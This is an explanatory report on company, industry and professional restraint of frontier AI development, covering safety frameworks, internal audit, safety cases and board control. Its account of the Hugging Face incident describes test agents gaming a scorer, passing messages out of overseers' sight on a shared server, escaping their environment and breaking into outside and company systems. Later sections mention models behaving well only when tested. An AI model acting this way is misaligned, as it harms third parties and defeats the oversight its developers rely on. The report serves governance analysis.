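# Restraining Dangerous AI Development from Within: Companies, Industry Bodies and Professions

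## What companies, industry bodies and professions can do

A handful of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. They decide what to train, how to test it and when it is fit for use, mostly before any customer or regulator has seen the result. Restraint from within covers the steps that these companies, the groups they form and their employees can take, without waiting for a law, to make harmful development less likely.

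A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta are among the best known. Dangerous development is the training, internal use or release of an AI system that could cause severe harm, either because people misuse it or because it acts outside its developer's control. Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, often before any public release. It can also be dangerous, for instance when a company uses its strongest model to help build the next one.

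### Three levels of action

The first level of restraint is the single company, whose managers and directors set rules for its work and can halt it. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its leading model, because internal tests showed the update fell short of the company's safety standard. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), a law firm's digest of the month's events, calls the decision a rare case of a developer halting a release for safety reasons.

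Companies can also act together through a contract, a shared standard or an industry body with rules for its members. Fladgate reports that in the autumn of 2026 OpenAI and its rival Anthropic were negotiating a legally binding agreement to test each other's commercial models for weaknesses.

The people who do the work can refuse a task, report a danger or speak in public, whether as employees of a firm or as members of a profession with its own standards. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement in which they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, so the line between staff and management is not sharp.

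The literature review *Advanced AI Governance* also sorts the options by actor, from AI labs, industry, academia and standard-setting bodies to states and international organisations. Of these, companies, industry bodies and professions are the ones that can act before a legislature does.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers. Nobody had told the agents to attack anyone. An agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, running programs and using other tools.

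OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and ran the test in a closed environment that it intended to have no open route to the internet and no way for agents to communicate with each other. A research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage in the intrusion, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now available to the public, also took part.

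Signs of trouble had appeared two months earlier. According to the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August, agents in training were leaving notes for one another on a shared internal server by mid-May, and by 26 May some had reached the internet. A team at OpenAI noticed both at about that time. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a test whose agents were using the server as an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later the agents' traffic knocked the server out. OpenAI repaired it, closed the gaps it had found and resumed testing on 7 July.

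The next day the agents found another way out. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also attacked OpenAI's own network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they could read 956 stored secrets there.

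Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). An internal alarm went off on 19 July, investigators linked the intrusion to OpenAI's agents on 20 July, and OpenAI announced this publicly on 21 July.

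METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies ways to keep AI systems under control, then examined what the agents had done. OpenAI invited them, chose the span of dates they examined, and had the right to redact. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board, that they posted more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

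The two accounts differ slightly on motive. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives more weight to the search for solutions online. In both accounts the agents were trying to cheat on the test, and much of their effort was pointless. Many already had the answer they needed, and OpenAI's version of the test did not have the extra check they were trying to defeat. Nearly all the tasks they discussed came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may have no solution.

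The incident did limited direct damage. Hugging Face said that the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets, whose names and files suggested links to this kind of test. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers. It called the incident a "warning shot", and the incident was serious because the agents got so far, and continued for so long, before anyone at OpenAI understood what was happening.

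Restraint needs to cover development as well as release. The harm in this case arose before any release, at a stage outsiders see little of. OpenAI had strong safeguards, but it had built them around its products and did not apply them to this test. When it later ran the same kind of test with the settings of its public chatbot, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. It also estimated that its current monitoring system, had it been running, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Both figures are the company's own and were worked out with hindsight, but they suggest that these protections would have reduced the danger if OpenAI had used them during the test.

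Miles Brundage, who formerly worked on policy at OpenAI, had described this gap before the incident. He argued in *Why We Need to Think Bigger in AI Policy (Literally)* that outside checks triggered by an upcoming launch may miss whole classes of risk, including internal deployment. The July agents were being tested and were not yet at work inside the company, but a check tied to launch would still have missed them. The mutual testing that OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating would also have missed them, since it covers only commercial models.

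How many other incidents go unreported is in dispute. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the state's central allegation is that OpenAI had publicly reported losing control of its agents 27 times during testing but told investigators it had happened more than 80 times. No court has tested the claim, and a loss of control is not the same as a successful attack. Axios reports that in the weeks after the July attack, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release tests.

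### Four ways a measure can lower risk

*Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (MIT AI Risk Initiative, 2025) collected 831 proposed measures from 13 documents and sorted them by type of activity: governance, technical security, day-to-day operations and transparency. This helps a company draw up a list of tasks, but it is less useful for explaining why a given measure should make harm less likely. Sorting measures by the four ways they act on a decision is more useful for that.

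A measure can require a safeguard to be in place before a risky step, such as a training run, test or release, can begin. Since the incident, OpenAI has required automated monitoring of the models' written reasoning in all training and testing where a model at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above uses tools. Such a requirement protects only the steps it names. Before July, for example, OpenAI's strongest safeguards applied to products and did not cover a prototype under test.

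A measure can also give someone the power to stop, which is different from setting a condition. On 27 June, responders had the alert and had traced it to the right test, but the run went on. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, it expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Doubt now leads to a pause, whereas in June it led to more testing. The power also has to work in practice. Fladgate notes that on 20 September an automated kill switch failed and a model ran for over two hours until engineers stopped it by hand.

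Other measures, such as audits, outside evaluations, incident reports and employees who speak up, reveal hidden facts. Facts can stay hidden within a company as well as from the public. One OpenAI team saw the message board in late May, but the leaders who handled the server failure in early July did not realize that it existed or understand what it meant. Disclosure lowers risk only when it reaches someone who can act on it, such as a board, a customer or a government, and they do act.

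Finally, a measure can change how much restraint disadvantages a company relative to its rivals. If every frontier developer must run the same lengthy test before a release, none of them falls behind the others by running it. The same holds if customers or insurers penalise a developer that skips it. This is the least developed of the four in the lists that companies work from. The MIT AI Risk Initiative has no category for it and mentions easing competitive pressure only as one of the conditions that researchers should investigate further.

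Many measures work in more than one way. In September 2026 six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on AI safety at the White House. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that, under the timetable that followed, each company is to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and aims to have an independent board committee review its compliance by 31 January 2027. The auditor may uncover facts that lead the committee to order a change. Because the dates are the same for all six, no signatory falls behind the others by keeping them, though a company can ignore them without breaking the law.

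### Restraint when rivals do not share it

A company that slows down alone loses sales and becomes less attractive to investors and recruits, while everyone shares the benefit. That benefit may not last, since a rival can build the same dangerous system a few months later. Game theorists have modelled this kind of race, and people inside it describe it in much the same way. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* wrote that each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) points out that the leading developers could in theory slow down whenever they liked, but that they compete at home and abroad, the White House does not want to lose its lead over China, and Anthropic and OpenAI have been preparing to sell shares to the public. Companies also see benefits in competition. In OpenAI's *People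 must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared safety standards but credited competition with driving progress and helping to prevent a concentration of power. Companies have sometimes delayed training despite the pressure. OpenAI held back training after the July incident, and Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Delays of weeks do a company much less commercial harm than the longer ones that a serious danger might call for.

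### Five views of what works

People who accept all of this still disagree about which measures to rely on. Some positions fit a view only loosely. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has argued that developers already have their own strong incentives to move at a safe pace, which is a claim about motives more than written rules. Brundage wants outsiders to judge the whole organisation, but he is concerned with its safety practices, not who owns or directs it. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* jointly asked for government help. Axios reports that others at OpenAI and Anthropic want their companies to stop training new models altogether.

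The views also overlap. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, appears twice in the table because he called for coordination among developers in September and by the end of November was arguing that only a legal mandate could ensure that every company complied.

| View | Who holds it, or comes closest | Main way it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules and risk management inside the company suffice | Zuckerberg comes closest | A condition before a risky step |
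| Control of the company matters more | Brundage comes closest | Power to stop |
| Rivals must bind one another | Amodei, Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind (September 2026) | The cost of restraint relative to rivals |
| The people who build the systems are the real check | Signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*, in part | Hidden facts brought to light, and power to stop through refusal to work |
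| Only law makes restraint hold | Amodei (November 2026); Mustafa Suleyman, head of AI at Microsoft | The cost of restraint relative to rivals, and a government's power to stop |

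## The case for safety rules and risk management inside the company

Managers and researchers at a frontier developer decide when to start a training run, which safeguards to leave on during a test, and whether to stop when a result looks strange. Outsiders usually hear of these decisions weeks later, if at all. People who favour internal rules conclude that the most direct way to prevent harm is to improve how the company makes these decisions.

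The staff also know the models and can act quickly. They can examine a model partway through training, read its written reasoning and close a gap in its test environment the same day. No regulator could have stepped in during the four days between OpenAI resuming testing and the start of the attack on Hugging Face.

Writing as a developer, Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that people can change the size of the risk, which depends on how carefully a company trains a model, how well it can look inside the model, and whether it will hold the model back when something looks wrong. He also describes how one company's good practice might spread. When recruits say that a safety practice drew them to Anthropic, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then take more interest in the practice. He gives no figures for this.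 He does not think internal measures are enough, and calls for legislation in the same essay.

Rules written in advance are supposed to supplement good judgement. A company that names its danger signs before it has a valuable model to protect will find it harder to explain them away later. A written goal can also help safety work compete with the next product for staff and money. In February 2026 Anthropic set itself the goal of being able, by 1 January 2027, to find jailbreaks (ways of getting a model past its safeguards) at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met the goal on 6 October 2026, by its own assessment.

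### How a frontier safety framework works

The main written rules are in frontier safety frameworks, the published policies that tie levels of model capability to required safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from an AI governance research institute, notes that lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on these frameworks. Most frameworks follow the same steps, which Anthropic's rules on chemical and biological weapons illustrate.

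The company first names a hazard, in this case that people without specialist training could use a model to make such a weapon. It then sets a capability threshold, a level of ability at which it must strengthen its safeguards or halt. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets this threshold at the point where a model could significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to obtain and use a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Because the threshold is a description, someone has to judge whether a set of test results fits it.

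Anthropic also has a numerical threshold for automated research, which a model crosses if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The other way to cross it is for AI progress to double in speed, plausibly because AI is doing the research. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and makes training methods three times as efficient, so the effective scale of training grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. At double the speed, two years of progress fit into one, and the scale grows by a factor of 9 × 9 = 81.

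Next the company tests the model. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that the policies share schedules for testing during training, before release and after release, and an intention to draw out everything the model can do. A test that doesn't try hard to do this can make a dangerous model look safe. Timing matters because a model can improve between tests. Anthropic's first policy therefore required a safety margin, so that a test would give warning while a model still needed six times as much effective computing power to reach the threshold. The company dropped the fixed number in October 2024 because it could not predict capabilities precisely enough to justify one.

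If the model has crossed the threshold, or the company cannot rule that out, the company must have the safeguards in place. For the weapons threshold, these include classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and answers), limits on who may bypass the classifiers, and security against theft of the model. Finally, someone reviews the evidence and decides whether to go on.

### Who decides, and what makes them stop

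The three best-known frameworks differ most at this last step. The Google DeepMind entry follows the wording quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison.

| Company | Who decides | What leads to a delay or a review |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, July 2026) | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; in some cases the board and a separate trust must also approve | A model past the automated research threshold, if Anthropic is clearly ahead of its rivals or if all rivals at that level can show strong safeguards |
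| OpenAI (*Preparedness Framework*, and its procedure as of November 2026) | Company leaders, advised by a Safety Advisory Group; a board committee oversees them | A safety review before each new stage; the "Critical" capability level |
| Google DeepMind (*Frontier Safety Framework*, 2025) | Named internal councils, such as the AGI Safety Council | An "alert threshold", which requires a response plan that the councils approve |

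Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. Anthropic replaced this simpler promise in February 2026, arguing that if one developer stops while the others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful one loses its influence. It now promises to delay only in the two situations in the table, and in the first only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.

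Anthropic remains free to stop at other times. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 the company announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. The freedom to stop gives less assurance than a duty to stop, because nobody can require the company to use it.

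A company can defend a risky model by arguing that its rivals' models are just as dangerous, so its own adds little risk. Anthropic's policy also requires extra approval when this argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then need the explicit consent of the board and of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic set up to represent its public mission, to approve the risk report.

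OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 requires adequate safeguards before release for a model at the "High" level. At the "Critical" level it also requires them during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has worked out what they should be. The company announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes the current procedure, in which a model must pass one safety review to move from research to internal deployment and another before release. This closes part of the gap that the July incident exposed. The wording on oversight is looser, since the Safety Advisory Group "may" review the company's conclusions.

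OpenAI also has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. It covers models that OpenAI has released, but it covers internal models only in some cases, where the risk is that a model gets around human oversight. OpenAI (2026) describes the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation, with practices that go beyond the legal minimum. For models still in development, the company's voluntary rules therefore matter more than the *Frontier Governance Framework*.

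### Three lines of defence

A framework can require a test without specifying who checks the test's quality. Banks and other large companies address this by dividing risk work among three groups, called the three lines of defence. The people who run an activity manage its risks day to day. A separate risk or compliance team sets the rules and challenges how the operating staff apply them. Internal audit, a team independent of management, checks whether the whole arrangement works and reports to the board.

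Jonas Schuett, a researcher at GovAI, proposed the model for AI companies in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023). At a frontier developer, the research and product teams would manage the risks of what they build, and specialists in risk, compliance and safety would oversee them. Schuett expected that the company would find risks nobody was covering, that its risk practices would work better, and that the board could supervise management without relying only on what management told it. He based his argument on how other industries organise themselves and had no results from AI companies.

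In a second paper from 2023, Schuett argued that frontier developers need internal audit in particular. Auditors could spot safety practices that do not work, give the board a more accurate picture of the risk and offer whistleblowers someone to contact. He also acknowledged that audits slow people down, that senior managers can capture the audit team, and that the benefit depends on whether individual auditors can recognise a bad practice.

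### What internal auditors could check

In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) worked through the design in more detail. They found little evidence that anyone was auditing whether frontier developers comply with their own safety frameworks. Outside groups test particular models and security firms certify particular systems, but hardly anyone examines the organisation as a whole.

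Auditors could examine the models, the systems around them, or how the company makes decisions. Auditors examining a model would check whether the tests for dangerous capabilities reflect what it can really do. This assesses the danger most directly, but it requires scarce specialists, and the findings quickly go out of date as people find new ways around the safeguards. Auditors examining the surrounding systems would check whether access controls, logs and alarms work in live use. Ordinary computer-security auditors already know how to do much of this, but they cannot tell the company how dangerous the model is.

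An audit of decision-making is the cheapest kind. Auditors rely mostly on interviews and documents to check whether the right people made decisions with the right information. But this kind of audit can miss the real problem. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, the American credit agency that suffered a huge data breach in 2017. Equifax had risk registers and incident policies on paper but had left a known software flaw unpatched.

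Gomez and colleagues favour a mixed audit team, with a permanent chief auditor inside the company who brings in outside specialists. Employees know the systems and can see sensitive material safely, but outsiders may doubt that they are impartial. A fully external team looks more independent, but it understands the company less well and sensitive material has to leave the company. A mixed team can keep the most sensitive files with the insiders, but this makes the outside check less thorough. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, for instance, it relied mainly on the company's answers to detailed questions and did not inspect most of the underlying evidence.

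Speed is the difficulty most specific to AI. In most industries, auditors examine high-risk areas about once a year. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models appear roughly every 110 days, so about three could come out between annual audits. Even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks, a third to a half of the time between releases. They suggest annual audits for governance, which changes slowly, and extra or continuous checks for the fastest-moving risks. The whole comparison is of designs, and its ratings of cost and friction are judgements that no developer has yet tested in practice.

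### Safety cases

A company has to make a safety case before it acts, whereas an audit usually reviews what the company has already done. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The method has a long history in safety-critical industries, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extended it to the decision to develop a model as well as the decision to release it. When a company relies on a threshold, work continues unless testers find signs of danger. A safety case instead puts the burden of proof on the developer, who must show why it is safe to continue.

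On 28 September 2026, two months after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI proposed applying this to training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and receives a score for each attempt, and models often learn to cheat. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could soon be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of capability brings unplanned behaviour.

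The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the proposal's three technical parts, each of which supports a claim by the developer. The first claim is that the model is unlikely to misbehave, because staff have removed flawed tasks from the training data and the scoring penalises cheating. The second is that a model that did misbehave could not escape its closed environment, because testers have repeatedly attacked that environment with partly trained versions of the model and fixed the weaknesses they found. The third is that staff would notice in time, because a live monitor watches the agents and keeps records that nobody can alter.

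The claims are connected, because a model that recognises a test may behave well only while the test lasts, which would undermine the evidence for the first claim and perhaps for the others. OpenAI therefore wants developers to measure how often models recognise a test, and to block a run if this happens too often. It also wants to hide the model's written reasoning from the automatic scorers, so that training does not teach the model to disguise its thinking.

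*OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes OpenAI's proposed management rules for frontier AI training. Several senior leaders, such as a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review the safety case for a training run, and each could veto the run. The leaders in charge of the run would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert within a set time, the run would pause automatically.

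The vetoes help more when the reviewers have separate sources of information. Suppose each of three reviewers has an even chance of spotting a fatal flaw. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one spots it is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. If all three read the same document, written by the team that wants to continue, the others will probably miss a flaw that one misses, and the chance could be close to 50%. An auditor or outside specialist with separate access to the evidence may therefore add more than a fourth executive.

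OpenAI's guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal deployment or release. By 18 November, the company reported that it had introduced safety cases and was slowing its releases as a result. It also now trains frontier models without live internet access.

### An example: a model crosses a cyber threshold in training

A model partway through reinforcement learning might become able to break into well-defended computer systems without human help, an ability that the company's framework lists as a threshold. The company can act only if a tester's finding reaches the people who can stop the run, and the finding can be lost at each step along the way.

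Safety tests may miss a dangerous capability. In the October 2024 entry of its public record of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admits several lapses. The company finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best from a model, such as letting it reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. But if a model were close to a capability threshold, the same omissions could make it appear to be below the threshold when it had already crossed it.

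If the tester does get an alarming score, the risk team has to decide whether it shows the ability the framework describes, and a cautious reading will be unpopular with the people whose run it would stop. The score may also not reach anyone outside the team that produced it, as happened at OpenAI with knowledge of the agents' message board.

The risk team may not even have a rule to apply. Anthropic's current table has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings and one for automated research, but none for cyberattacks. Staff could still raise the alarm about a cyber risk, and managers could still stop the run, but no threshold would oblige them to. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days if an internal model poses much greater risks than its predecessors, but this duty covers only misalignment and automated research.

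The executive then has a clear warning, but acting on it costs money. Pausing a large run wastes expensive computing time while rivals continue. Safeguards cost money even when nothing goes wrong. OpenAI's new monitoring, for example, adds about 20% to the computing power it needs, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). An executive could accept the finding and still go ahead, arguing that a rival will soon have the same capability. Anthropic's rule would send a decision based on that argument to the board, and OpenAI's proposal would let any one of the reviewing leaders block it.

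Auditors will probably arrive after the decision. They can establish whether the test was sound, whether the risk team reported the result and whether the executive had the authority to continue, but they do not normally stop a run. If cyber testing is not in that year's audit plan, they may not review any of this.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the risk report, the internal criticism of it and the decision before the board receives them. Directors who hear only from management cannot easily tell what it left out, which is why the auditor's separate line to the board is so important in Schuett's model. As a further safeguard, Anthropic shows the unredacted report to at least 200 employees, any of whom might notice that a result is missing.

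In August 2026, a similar finding did reach OpenAI's leadership. Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* that the company determined its Astra model might have reached the Critical level for cyber capability and paused some of its frontier training. The episode shows that a company can act on such a finding. But the Hugging Face attack was already public and OpenAI was under intense scrutiny, so the pause is weak evidence that the threshold alone would have been enough to make the company act.

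### Expert support for these practices

Few of these ideas are controversial among specialists. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, a 2023 paper by Schuett and colleagues at GovAI, surveyed 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society on whether leading developers should adopt each of 50 practices. On average, 85.2% of respondents agreed with a practice. Agreement reached 98% for the most popular ones, which included risk assessments before release, tests for dangerous capabilities, outside audits of models and red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

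The survey is useful historical evidence that the main items in today's frameworks had wide support before most companies had a framework, but it does not show that those items work. The respondents gave opinions about what companies should do when almost nobody had results to consult, and some worked for the companies concerned. Doctors have sometimes agreed just as firmly on treatments that later failed in trials.

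### Objections and replies

Auditors need a standard to judge a company against. Financial auditors can compare a company's books with accounting rules that thousands of firms share, but no such rules exist for deciding whether a model is safe enough. Anthropic acknowledges this problem for outside reviews of its risk reports, saying there are "no well-established organizations or procedures" and describing its own efforts as an experiment. It also commissions an outside check, roughly once a year, of whether it followed its policy. That check doesn't assess whether the decisions were good, so a company could pass it by perfectly following a weak policy.

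Much of the work, however, does not depend on new standards. Established guides already cover access controls, alarms, incident response and reporting to a board, and failures in these ordinary controls did much to prolong the July incident. An auditor would not have needed a theory of AI risk to find that product safeguards were missing from a dangerous test. The objection is stronger for audits of the models themselves, because the auditor has to judge whether a test reveals what a model can do, and experts are still working out how to tell.

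A different criticism is that good management may not be enough even if everyone follows it. In his blog post *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that present safeguards solve most of the problems with present systems. He objects that Amodei asserts without argument that competent work and moderate caution will keep the risk acceptable as AI becomes more capable than people. In his view, even the best current practice is far from adequate, so companies competing to match it also speed up the race. A defender of internal rules can answer that a framework should require a company to stop development when safeguards fall short. That answer works only if the requirement is firm, and Anthropic's has become more conditional.

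Companies write the thresholds that bind them, and can change them. In March 2025 Anthropic had two thresholds for automated research. A model would cross the lower one if it could do all the work of an entry-level researcher. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic reported that its newest model had not crossed the lower threshold, but that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later it issued a complete rewrite of the policy. The current threshold is met if a model could replace the entire research staff, or if the pace of progress doubles. In July 2026 Anthropic narrowed it again, so that the second test is not met if AI greatly speeds up research but other factors hold overall progress steady.

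The sequence does not prove that Anthropic changed the threshold to avoid crossing it. The company has given reasons for the changes and acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". It also kept a separate threshold for misaligned systems, which covers some of the same danger. Early thresholds were partly guesses, and a company that could never correct them would end up enforcing bad ones. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, giving his own views in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, adds that the company could always revise the policy and had warned it might do so if rivals did not make similar commitments.

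His point is accurate, but it also supports much of the objection, because the policy never bound Anthropic as tightly as many readers believed. The policy still provides a check on how the company changes it. Anthropic publishes each new version with a list of changes, so outsiders can see when a threshold has changed. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes and the board approves them after consulting the trust, so the strength of the rules depends on how willing the directors are to refuse.

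## The case for changing who controls the company

A director who refuses to weaken a safety rule needs the legal power to refuse and needs to stay on the board afterwards. People who want to change who controls AI companies argue that a safety rule lasts only while those who can overrule it support it, so ownership, board membership and directors' legal duties matter more than the rule's wording.

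Brundage comes close to this view with what he calls the Volkswagen problem. Volkswagen falsified its emissions results with cars that behaved differently when tested. A developer with enough at stake could likewise show inspectors a different model from the one it uses, and no test of that model would expose the deception. The inspectors would have to examine the company itself, for instance by asking whether managers had pressed engineers to meet an unrealistic schedule. People who think control of the company matters most would also ask who appoints those managers.

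Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that shareholders in an ordinary company elect a board of directors, which chooses and oversees the chief executive and other leaders. Shareholders who want faster growth can therefore pressure the person who decides whether a training run goes ahead. Reformers have proposed changing the directors' duties, letting someone with no financial interest in the company appoint them, or giving a committee or the staff a veto.

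### The public benefit corporation

Directors normally have a fiduciary duty, meaning a legal duty to look after shareholders' interests. In a public benefit corporation, directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and a public purpose the company has adopted. OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations.

The change matters most when the profitable choice is also the dangerous one. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, gives the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. He argues that Musk's offer was so high that Twitter's directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing it, even if they had thought him the wrong owner. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that a public benefit charter aims to free directors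 from that constraint. Directors who delay a lucrative AI model have the same protection. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that Anthropic has warned investors it may delay or abandon opportunities for its public purpose, even when this reduces the value of their shares in the near term.

But the form permits restraint more than it requires it. The directors decide how to strike the balance, and experts told Ortutay that Anthropic has wide leeway in judging whether it benefits society. Under section 367 of Delaware's General Corporation Law, only shareholders can sue directors for failing to balance these interests. Those suing must together own 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, either 2% or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's valuation of about $1.5 trillion, 2% would be worth $30 billion, so the $2 million threshold is the relevant one, and many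 investment funds could meet it. People whom a dangerous model might harm cannot sue on this ground unless they own enough shares, and a fund that sues may well do so because it thinks the directors are too cautious.

### Nonprofit control and the crisis of November 2023

A nonprofit has no shareholders, so nobody can vote out its directors for making too little profit. In 2023 a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI, and its directors had no fiduciary duty to increase profits. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had helped design this structure to protect the company's work from market pressure.

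On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft, the company's main investor, pressed for his return, as did venture capitalists and OpenAI staff, who held equity in a company worth more than $80 billion. Within five days Altman was chief executive again. Most of the directors who had removed him then left the board (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026).

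The directors had the legal right to make the decision but not the power to make it last. Above all, they lacked the support of the staff, without whom a board has little left to control. Microsoft and the venture capitalists could not outvote the directors, but the company depended on their backing, and the directors had no money to replace what they supplied. The board's brief public statement gave employees and investors little basis for judging the dismissal. The directors also had no smaller step that would have settled the matter. Removing a chief executive threatens every employee's job and equity at once, whereas delaying a single model requires much less of everyone.

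The crisis showed that people with no vote on the board can reverse its decision when the company cannot work without them. It did not directly test whether a board can stop dangerous development. An independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, led to the dismissal, although Stokel-Walker notes that people still dispute what happened. Staff might have backed a board that showed them evidence of a dangerous model.

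### OpenAI's structure since 2025

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial business into a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation owns 26% of the business, and investors and other shareholders own the rest. But only the Foundation can appoint directors, and it can remove any of them.

Part of this arrangement rests on a memorandum of understanding between OpenAI and California's attorney general, who had set conditions for not objecting to the change. Delaware's attorney general also reviewed the change. OpenAI can rewrite its own safety framework, but the memorandum is an agreement with a party outside the company. Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law specialist, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement protects the nonprofit's role better than earlier proposals, which would have left it mainly making charitable grants, with little control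 over the business.

The memorandum also gives explicit powers to the Safety and Security Committee, a group of directors within the Foundation. The committee can require changes to safety procedures and halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds. Normally the chief executive, or someone acting for him, decides whether a model is safe enough to release, after hearing from the internal Safety Advisory Group. The committee can overrule him in favour of caution without dismissing him, which makes its power easier to use than the power of dismissal that the board tried to use in 2023.

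However, the committee's explicit veto covers only releases, so the committee could not have used it to stop the July test whose agents attacked Hugging Face. The committee can also change safety procedures, so it could demand stronger safeguards for tests, but to do so in time it would have to know they were missing.

The committee's independence is also incomplete. Many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business they supervise, and Aprill doubts that they can ignore its potential profits. OpenAI has tried to reduce the problem. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, serves only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the Foundation's board in September 2026, attends meetings of the commercial board as an observer without a vote. But Aprill points out that outsiders can hardly tell how well these arrangements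 work, because the company has to publish little about them.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

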